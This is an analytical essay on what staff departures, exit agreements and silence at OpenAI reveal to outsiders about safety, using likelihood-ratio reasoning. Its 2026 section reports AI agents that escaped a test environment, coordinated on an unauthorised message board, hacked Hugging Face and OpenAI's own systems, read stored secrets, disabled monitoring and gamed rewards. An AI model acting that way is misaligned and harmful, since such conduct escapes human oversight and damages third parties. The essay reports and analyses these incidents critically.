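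The best-documented episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but he admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Murati's testimony does not establish that OpenAI skipped the review, but it is much stronger evidence than Sutskever's account because she was describing what Altman said to her and had checked it with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel at the time.

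Musk's lawyers claimed that it had. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert witness, to assume this. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer explains why directors might object to a false statement about a harmless product, but it isn't evidence of what happened.

Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". That helps OpenAI's case, since she knew more about Altman's conduct than the directors did. But her examples included a false statement about a safety review, so a problem she classed as management could also weaken safety oversight. According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever also linked Altman's behaviour to safety, concluding that it did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

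People still disagree about how serious these episodes were. Taylor and Summers denied that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, but some concerns could still have been real. Three incidents over about a year might be ordinary confusion at a fast-growing company, or they might be the few that directors happened to discover. The board learned of two of them only because Toner asked for documents and an employee spoke to McCauley. This suggests that it could have missed others, though nobody has shown that it did.

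The evidence about safety conditions therefore mostly concerns candour inside the company. It is weaker evidence about testing, because a model that skipped one committee's review might still have gone through many other tests. Outsiders could learn more about authority within five days, even without knowing why the board had acted. The board used its main power, which was to dismiss the chief executive, and had to reverse itself. Altman later called this "its own kind of governance failure", since the board's legal right to fire him had not worked in practice. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

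### Why the board said so little

The directors have never fully explained their silence, but later evidence suggests several reasons for it. One is that they did not expect to need a longer explanation. WilmerHale found that they had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Another is that they could not test the announcement on managers, investors or staff beforehand, because they feared Altman would stop them if he found out.

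Their evidence was also hard to publish. They had a long list of episodes, each with a possible innocent explanation, and had not checked many of them with the people involved. A detailed public accusation could have led to a defamation suit and exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources, and one false example would have discredited the rest. Toner complained that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision.

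The board's silence hurt it almost at once. Many employees assumed the worst, as we would expect from the unravelling argument, but they suspected the directors and not Altman. They had worked with Altman for years, and many barely knew the people who had fired him. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to describe "an evil coup". Without any facts from the directors, staff had little basis for judging that description.

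The board might have had to reverse its decision even if it had explained it more fully. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than anyone, and both signed the letter demanding Altman's return because they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. By Monday the employees also had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, so they would risk much less by leaving. A full explanation would have been most likely to work on Friday, before employees had taken a public position. It might at least have kept Shear on the board's side.

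Outsiders also had to wait for evidence about the dismissal. Toner's examples came after six months, Sutskever's deposition after nearly two years, and Murati's testimony after two and a half years. Much of the sworn evidence became public only because Musk, who owned a competing lab, sued OpenAI over a different matter.

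## OpenAI, 2024: departures under agreements not to criticise

Six months after Altman returned to OpenAI, the two leaders of its Superalignment team left in the same week. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Their parting statements gave outsiders opposite impressions of the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote a warm farewell, while Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety.

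OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's exit on May 14 by publishing a message from Altman to staff. Altman said that Sutskever had something "personally meaningful" to work on. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Fortune interpreted his exit as driven by personal interests rather than safety.

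The statement deserved little weight as evidence about safety. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return and had no access to his team's research, so he had not seen OpenAI from the inside for six months. Readers also did not know about his 52-page memo against Altman, or that he had thought Altman's conduct bad for building safe AGI. He may have become more hopeful between writing the memo and leaving, but his stake in OpenAI also gave him a reason to stay on good terms with the company. He valued the stake at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026), though it was presumably worth much less when he left.

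Leike explained his resignation on X that Friday. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not measure how far safety had lost priority, but Leike also said that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" (computing power), which reporters could check with his colleagues.

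### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra capacity in between, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn's questions.

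Even so, outsiders could not easily prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the company had not said how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know which of several schedules applied. If all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the team could have expected 20 units in its first year, or 5, or only 1 or 2 with most of the rest in the fourth year. When OpenAI closed the team after about ten months, it might not yet have fallen behind on the last schedule, but it had dispersed the people who were supposed to use the remaining computing power.

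Kahn's sources also disagreed about why the team was short of computing power. Five said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. Several said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more. The team could therefore have lost computing power because Sutskever had tried to dismiss Altman, without anyone deciding that safety mattered less. For outsiders interested in safety conditions, the result was the same either way. The team had too few chips for its more ambitious ideas, and in May OpenAI reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

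Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but the evidence did not establish this. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and they described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Critics could reasonably call this a mistake or an excuse, but a lab can take a danger seriously and still choose the wrong research. Kahn's sources and Leike gave outsiders good evidence that one research programme had lost staff and computing power, but much less evidence about how OpenAI tested the models it was about to release.

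All of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity. Some feared for their jobs, and some feared losing shares they had already earned.

### What leavers signed

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, as Business Insider noted. OpenAI employees earned theirs gradually, and the part already earned was called vested equity. Employees who left were given a "general release" to sign, which gives up legal claims against a former employer. The release also contained a non-disparagement agreement and a confidentiality clause. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed that former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

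OpenAI told departing employees that they would forfeit their vested equity if they refused to sign. If they signed and later criticised the company, it could take the equity back. Piper reported that some leavers had only seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so employees could usually sell their equity only at sales the company organised. When some leavers objected to the threat of losing their equity, OpenAI warned that it could exclude them from those sales.

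Outsiders who did not know about the agreements saw only that people left and said nothing. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024 without explanation and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. Some readers guessed that he had signed an agreement he could not mention. That was a sensible inference from his answer, but it did not explain why he had left.

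Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He then told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Piper published the terms of the agreement the same week Sutskever and Leike left.

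Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. The threat could still have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, since Kokotajlo seems to have been the first to refuse to sign.

Piper then published incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, that gave the company power over vested equity and carried Altman's signature. The signature proves that Altman had the chance to learn of the provision, but not that he read it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

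On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Senior people were the most likely to have the bargaining power to get such a promise, so the exception may cover some of the leaders whose silence outsiders most want to interpret.

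### What the agreements did to silence

Suppose that people who are free to speak criticise a badly run lab half the time when they leave, and a well-run lab a tenth of the time. Half of those leaving the bad lab then stay silent, compared with nine-tenths of those leaving the good one:

likelihood ratio of silence = 50% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.56

A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis that the lab is badly run, so silence is mildly reassuring. Now suppose that an exit agreement cuts both rates of criticism tenfold, to 5% and 1%:

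likelihood ratio of silence = 95% ÷ 99% ≈ 0.96

One person's silence after leaving is now almost no evidence about how well the lab is run. The difference is much larger when outsiders consider several leavers at once. The table assumes that an outsider initially thinks the lab is equally likely to be well or badly run. The rates are invented, and the last row treats each person's decision as independent.

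| | Leavers free to speak | Leavers under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of criticism | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Probability of a badly run lab after one silent leaver | 36% | 49% |
| Probability of a badly run lab after five silent leavers | 5% | 45% |

An outsider who did not know about the agreements could have seen five people leave quietly and become almost sure that the lab was well run, when they should barely have changed their estimate. Colleagues influence each other, so five silent departures are weaker evidence than either column of the table implies. The mistake is still serious because, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had bound hundreds of former employees to these agreements.

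The ratio for criticism is the same in both columns because the agreement reduces criticism by the same factor at both labs. The silence of most other leavers therefore gave outsiders no reason to discount Leike's complaint. An agreement might even make criticism more informative, if it deters people with minor grievances more than people who are seriously alarmed. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth was good evidence that he meant what he said, although sincere people can be wrong about a company.

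Outsiders often don't know whether a particular person has signed anything. If they think an agreement is as likely as not, whatever the lab is like, silence has a ratio of about 0.77:

(½ × 50% + ½ × 95%) ÷ (½ × 90% + ½ × 99%) ≈ 0.77

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to remove this doubt, borrowed from internet companies that feared secret government demands for customer data. A company could state on its website that it had never received such a demand, and delete the statement if one arrived. A former employee can likewise state that they are under no duty to avoid criticising OpenAI. Cullen O'Keefe, who left to become research director at the Institute for Law & AI, did so. In the example, a statement like O'Keefe's brings the ratio for silence back down to 0.56.

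At first, few former employees publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from their agreements not to criticise it. This was only weak evidence that OpenAI had not released others, because former employees later said they knew of many people who had received the release letter but never mentioned it publicly.

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI sent the letter, a group of whistleblowers accused the company of putting profit and growth first and of using restrictive agreements to stop workers from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Kokotajlo, a member of the group, calling the company's race to build AGI reckless. The timing is consistent with the agreements having held back criticism but doesn't prove it, since Kokotajlo was already free to criticise and the press attention in May could have encouraged the others.

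OpenAI released former employees only from the promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality papers he had signed when he joined. A former employee bound in this way can call a lab reckless but may not be able to describe the test or meeting that led them to think so. After May 2024, outsiders therefore heard more opinions from former employees, but not necessarily more facts they could check.

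### Later departures

By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including Markov and the co-founder John Schulman. The list shows that staff were leaving, but outsiders also need to know how many people remained, how many OpenAI hired and what work stopped. Schulman went to Anthropic, so his departure may have weakened safety research at OpenAI while strengthening it at Anthropic.

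Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for AGI, gave a much fuller account when he left in October. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, that he wanted to be more independent, and that he had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He did not call any one reason decisive.

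He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. This sentence is poor evidence that OpenAI was less safe than its competitors, although it reads like an accusation against his employer when taken alone. He applied it to every lab and to the world, thought that OpenAI's leaders would not find it controversial, and distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, particularly on safety and security.

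The complaint about publishing was more specific, and Fortune (2024) linked it to Altman's earlier rebuke of Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner, however, was not an employee whose papers the company reviewed. Brundage thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's rules. To check how strict the rules had become, outsiders would need to see papers that the company had blocked or delayed. Outsiders could more easily check what happened to his team. He wrote that OpenAI was moving the team's economists under a new chief economist and dividing everyone else among other teams.

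Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She gave the breakup of that team, which Brundage had already described, as part of her reason. She also told colleagues that she could not see a place at OpenAI to continue her kind of policy research.

Some of the most important changes happened without anyone leaving the company. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons. In July 2024, without a public announcement, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, said on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had left the post about three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team working on health care. He said he wanted to return to hands-on work after years as a manager. Outsiders could confirm that he had changed jobs,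 but not that this wish was his only motive.

A company spokesperson said that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee led by Sandhini Agarwal, now handled decisions about such risks. This partly answered the question of who had authority, but the new edition of OpenAI's safety rules, published the day after Candela's announcement, did not name the committee's members.

The new rules were better evidence than any outsider's guess about Candela, because anyone could read them and compare them with the old ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, did so and found that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects, such as bioengineering. Adler was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the rules, but he objected that it had removed this commitment quietly.

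In July 2026, Gizmodo listed the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership. The list included Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after him. Gizmodo gave no reason for Vallone's exit. It omitted Mądry and Candela, so a reader would not have learned from the list that the Preparedness team had lost its leader twice in less than a year.

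## OpenAI, 2026: departures and safety incidents on one timeline

By the end of 2024 OpenAI had lost the leaders of two safety teams. More safety staff left in 2026, and in July the company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Whether the departures gave outsiders any warning of the break-in depends largely on the dates of these events, some of which OpenAI made public months late.

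### Who left and what each side said

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February that OpenAI had closed a team it created in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Most of the other entries below come from CNN (2026), Quartz (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A dash means these reports give no reason.

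| When | Who | What OpenAI said | What the person said |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mission Alignment team closes and its seven staff change teams | Its head, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" | — |
| February 10 (reported) | Ryan Beiermeister, safety executive, dismissed | She discriminated against a male employee | The accusation is "absolutely false" |
| February 11 | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | — | "Deep reservations" about advertising |
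| April | Kevin Weil (science), Bill Peebles (Sora video app), Srinivas Narayanan (business applications) | The science group's work is moving into other teams | — |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams | — | — |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | — | No specific reason |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Safety work should be closer to model development | — |
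| July | Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy | She stays on as an adviser | A long medical recovery |
| August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | — | — |
| August | Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | The company's focus is changing | — |
| October 1 (reported) | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety team, dismissed | They mishandled sensitive information | They kept to the norms of the time |
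| October 3 (reported) | David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team | It is tightening security and monitoring | OpenAI is not taking enough care |

Nine of the 16 people who left worked on safety or ethics, including all four who were openly dismissed. The table can't show that OpenAI dismisses safety staff more readily than others, because journalists choose which exits to cover and are more likely to report the firing of a safety researcher than that of a sales manager.

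Both sides gave a reason for Beiermeister's dismissal, but outsiders have no way to tell which account is true. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, and OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she raised. If OpenAI did fire her for objecting, that would reflect badly on how it treats dissent, but her objection was about sexual content, not the control of AI agents.

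Axios gave Agarwal's exit one sentence, but her departure may affect authority within OpenAI more than some of the others, because in 2025 she led the Safety Advisory Group, the company's committee on catastrophic risks. Outsiders would learn more by finding out who leads that committee now than by guessing why she left.

### The October dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the three October dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources said the researchers had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News) quotes a statement in which OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies and "the trust essential to our work". As with Altman's dismissal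 in 2023, OpenAI gave a reason but did not disclose the facts behind it.

The researchers supplied some of those facts a week later in their own posts on X, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

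Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. By their account, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

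Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means keeping their reasoning readable to people who check it for misbehaviour. According to the letter, he cleared this work with his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his post on X, where he said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

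OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

Much of what both sides say could be true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody had handled an investigation like this before and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", so Korbak could have told METR something in good faith that his managers later judged to be a breach. ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026) quotes Achiam, who had left in July, accepting that safety researchers should not be free to reveal every technical secret but insisting that the type of information mattered a great deal. Outsiders did not know which type was at issue. Passing METR the design of an unreleased model would be very different from passing it an early finding about the incident it was there to investigate.

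Wang's account would be the easiest to check. Requests to an IT department usually leave records, and the executive knows whether Wang reported the email. OpenAI could confirm or refute her account without revealing the email's contents. Her case also shows how a shared announcement can mislead. Someone who read that three researchers had passed secrets to an outside group would have misunderstood her case, even judging by the reason she says OpenAI gave her.

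The researchers denied being the source of a September 1 article in *The Information* about concerns over OpenAI's latest model, Astra. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Rumours like these offered explanations that OpenAI's statement had not. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak.

Whatever its motive, OpenAI fired METR's technical contact and two other people who worked on safety. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw its promise to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps such a promise much more easily than they can check why it fired someone.

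### How the July break-in came to light

On July 21, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, described the break-in as an unintended result of the models trying to solve a test of their hacking ability. The company had turned off some safeguards during the test so that the results would show the models' full ability.

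OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text. According to the Washington Examiner's summary of the findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Until then the public had thought that one or two agents were responsible for the attack.

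The technical report also gave dates for several earlier events, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The table's start and end dates for the break-in come from Redwood Research's edition of the investigators' report (2026), which covers June 26 to July 13.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI described it publicly | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Late May | August 26 | About three months |
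| A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | June 27 | August 26 | 60 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | First half of July | July 21 | At least eight days |
| Agents break into part of OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | August 26 | 38 days |

OpenAI had mentioned the message board at the Black Hat security conference earlier in August, but the account of what staff saw in May and June came in the report.

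In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. On November 16, California sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

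If that is right, outsiders know of at most a third of the cases. The other 50 or so could all date from before the first departure of the year or after the last one, and nobody outside the company and the attorney general's office can tell. A monthly count of published incidents therefore partly reflects what OpenAI chose to publish.

Delayed disclosure also changes the apparent order of events. The press reported Bakalar's exit in the week of August 14. Someone following the news would have read about the exit first and about the May and June warnings at least 12 days later, even though the June alert came about seven weeks before the exit was reported. Exits tend to become public within days because colleagues and journalists notice them, but a company can keep quiet about an incident in its test environment for months, so departures will often seem to predict incidents that have already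 happened.

### Whether the exits came before the incidents

OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, and the press reported Beiermeister's dismissal, about three months before staff saw agents misusing the message board. The July exits of Agarwal, Achiam, Heidecke and Simo came after that sighting and the June 27 alert. The October exits can't count as warnings of the break-in, because they came after it and partly because of it. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation, and Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as one of his reasons for leaving.

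That leaves the early exits, which look more like a warning than they were. Take each month from March to November and ask whether anyone in the table of exits had left in the three calendar months before it. The answer is yes for all nine months. An analyst could therefore have "confirmed" the warning no matter when the break-in happened. In terms of the likelihood ratio:

probability of a recent exit before a month with an incident ÷ probability of a recent exit before a month without one = 100% ÷ 100% = 1

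A signal has to be absent some of the time to be informative, and people leave OpenAI too often for that.

The stated reasons for the early exits don't suggest a warning about agents escaping from tests either. In public, the people who left from February to July cited advertising or health, gave no specific reason, or disputed an accusation of discrimination. If their exits had been such a warning, at least one of them would probably have mentioned monitoring, test environments or the speed of releases. Some may have known more and felt bound by confidentiality, as former employees were in 2024, but outsiders can't infer a warning from their silence.

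### Safety staff and commercial staff compared

Safety staff should know more about danger than product and commercial leaders, so we might expect their departures to predict safety incidents better. The same three-month test can compare the two groups, leaving out Hitzig, who belongs to neither. The safety group includes ethics staff, and the other group consists of the product and commercial leaders who left in April, July and August.

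| Group | Months (March–November) that followed a recent exit | Before the May sighting? | Before the June alert? | Before the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics staff | 7 of 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Product and commercial leaders | 7 of 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both groups had recent exits before seven of the nine months, so neither group's exits were more likely to precede an incident simply because they were more frequent. Yet the only two months that did not follow a recent safety exit were June and July, when the alert sounded and the agents broke in. Read literally, the timeline makes the departure of the man who oversaw a video app a better warning of the break-in than any exit from the safety teams.

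Nobody should believe that result, because it depends on the width of the window and on counting the three events separately. If the window is widened to six months, the February exits also count, and both groups of exits come before all three events. The events are also connected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces how a message board emerged and came back after being wiped, and how the break-in followed. The three events should probably be counted as one incident.

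How many would be enough? If safety exits come before seven months in nine by chance alone, the probability that they come before every one of n unrelated incidents is:

(7/9)ⁿ

The probability of a perfect record by chance is 78% for one incident and falls below 5% only at 12. Chance would therefore be an unlikely explanation only if the record were perfect over at least a dozen unrelated incidents, all with known dates. OpenAI has published 27 cases, but many may share a cause, and the more than 50 others could break the pattern.

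The evidence from 2026 is far too thin to show whether exits of safety staff are informative. The one comparison it allows shows the opposite of what we would expect if they were.

Departures also give only a small sample of employee opinion. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the pace of AI development. Signatures from that many people who stayed in their jobs are better evidence of opinion inside the company than the departures of nine people, only some of whom left by choice.

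### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI conceded in its own report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, because people who know the outcome remember the signs that pointed to it and forget the others. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring tool raises 100 alerts of similar seriousness in a year and one of them comes before a serious break-in (both figures are invented). Ignoring that alert would later look like a blunder, but when it came in, the engineers on call faced a 1% chance that it mattered. To judge their decision, outsiders would need to know how many such alerts the engineers had seen before and what came of them.

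Even so, California has a stronger case than this example implies. The alert was specific enough for the people who responded to trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and another team had seen much the same behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products, which it was not using in that test, would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. Its training may even have encouraged the behaviour. Sabin reports that in some training runs models earned rewards after getting around broken tools by exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings.

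OpenAI's admissions are credible because it had good reason to play these failings down while several states were asking questions. The admissions also bear directly on testing and oversight. No outsider could have inferred from the departures that a message board existed, that staff had seen it in May, or that the production safeguards were switched off.

The same distortion affects how people remember exits. Anyone who now sees the exits of Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal as warning signs could test that view by writing down what they would have predicted in February from the closure of the Mission Alignment team. That team promoted the company's mission, so its closure might have suggested that OpenAI would care less about sharing the benefits of AI, but hardly that a test environment would leak.

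### Whether the exits set OpenAI apart

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in response to the lawsuit that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He was defending his employer, but there is evidence for his claim. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

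Departures of safety staff were not a good sign of which labs would have such incidents. Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, so outsiders would have been wrong to take comfort from the lack of a similar exodus there. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, probably the most publicised of the year, came in September, after the company had disclosed its own case.

This doesn't establish that the labs are equally safe. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets such as passwords. An incident on that scale may well reflect worse conditions than a smaller one elsewhere. But published counts can't show which lab is safer, because they depend on how candid each lab is. If one lab has 80 incidents and publishes 27, while another has 40 and publishes 30, the second will look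 slightly worse despite having half as many. Counts also rise with the amount of testing, since a lab that never tests its models' hacking ability will have no escapes from such tests to report.

Outsiders also can't compare OpenAI's 16 exits with those at other labs without a base rate for each lab. The October dismissals are more unusual than the total. I know of no other lab that fired people who had just investigated one of its safety failures, but a single unexplained episode is weak evidence of how a company usually behaves.

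### Four explanations for the exits

Axios attributed the summer's exits more to strategy than to the general churn of AI talent. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Greg Brockman, its president, was rebuilding the leadership to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and he replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, formerly president of the security company Wiz. Another unnamed source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The April exits also fit this explanation, since OpenAI was shutting down side projects at the time and had already closed the Sora app.

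This explanation fits the commercial leaders' departures well, though unnamed sources at a company about to sell shares have a motive to describe upheaval as planned. It fits Heidecke's exit less well, because the merger of safety and research that accompanied it was the second in less than two years and may have reduced the safety team's independence. Preparing for a listing could also make safety worse, since a company that wants to impress investors may rush its releases.

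Health explains one of the departures, Simo's. She took medical leave before she stepped down, and OpenAI kept her as an adviser, which it would be less likely to do if it had pushed her out. There is no positive evidence to justify suspicion.

Competition for staff is a plausible cause of exits at any AI lab. In January OpenAI hired three people from Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Fidji Simo said the move had been "in the works for several weeks", Fortune (2026) reported. One of the three, Barret Zoph, had left OpenAI in 2024, and Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, had also gone to Thinking Machines. People can move between labs like this without any grievance. But none of the 16 people in the table gave a rival's offer as a reason, so this explanation for their exits is inferred from what usually happens in the industry.

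The remaining explanation, a loss of confidence in safety, is firmly established for Robinson. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay for *The Atlantic*, in which he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He was in a good position to judge because he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules on catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases.

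According to ifanr, some unimpressed readers said that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to reveal how many shares they held and sold. The request is reasonable, but the answer would show whether Robinson was financially able to speak out, not whether he was right. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next".

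Mark Chen, the chief research officer, also acknowledged strain while defending the reorganisation. In remarks that Gizmodo quoted from Wired, he said that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that it now had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. Such an admission from an executive still in charge of research is better evidence of strain than an unexplained exit. It does not show that the strain made Heidecke leave, and Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products sooner.

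OpenAI's decision to shelve the launch of its Astra model in the week of the October dismissals counts against that interpretation. Constantin reported that OpenAI did so after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Someone at OpenAI could therefore still stop a major release three months after the head of safety systems had left and the safety teams had moved under a research executive. But OpenAI was under investigation and the public was watching, so shelving this launch doesn't guarantee that it would stop another model that failed its tests.

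## xAI, Thinking Machines and Anthropic, 2026: other reasons for leaving

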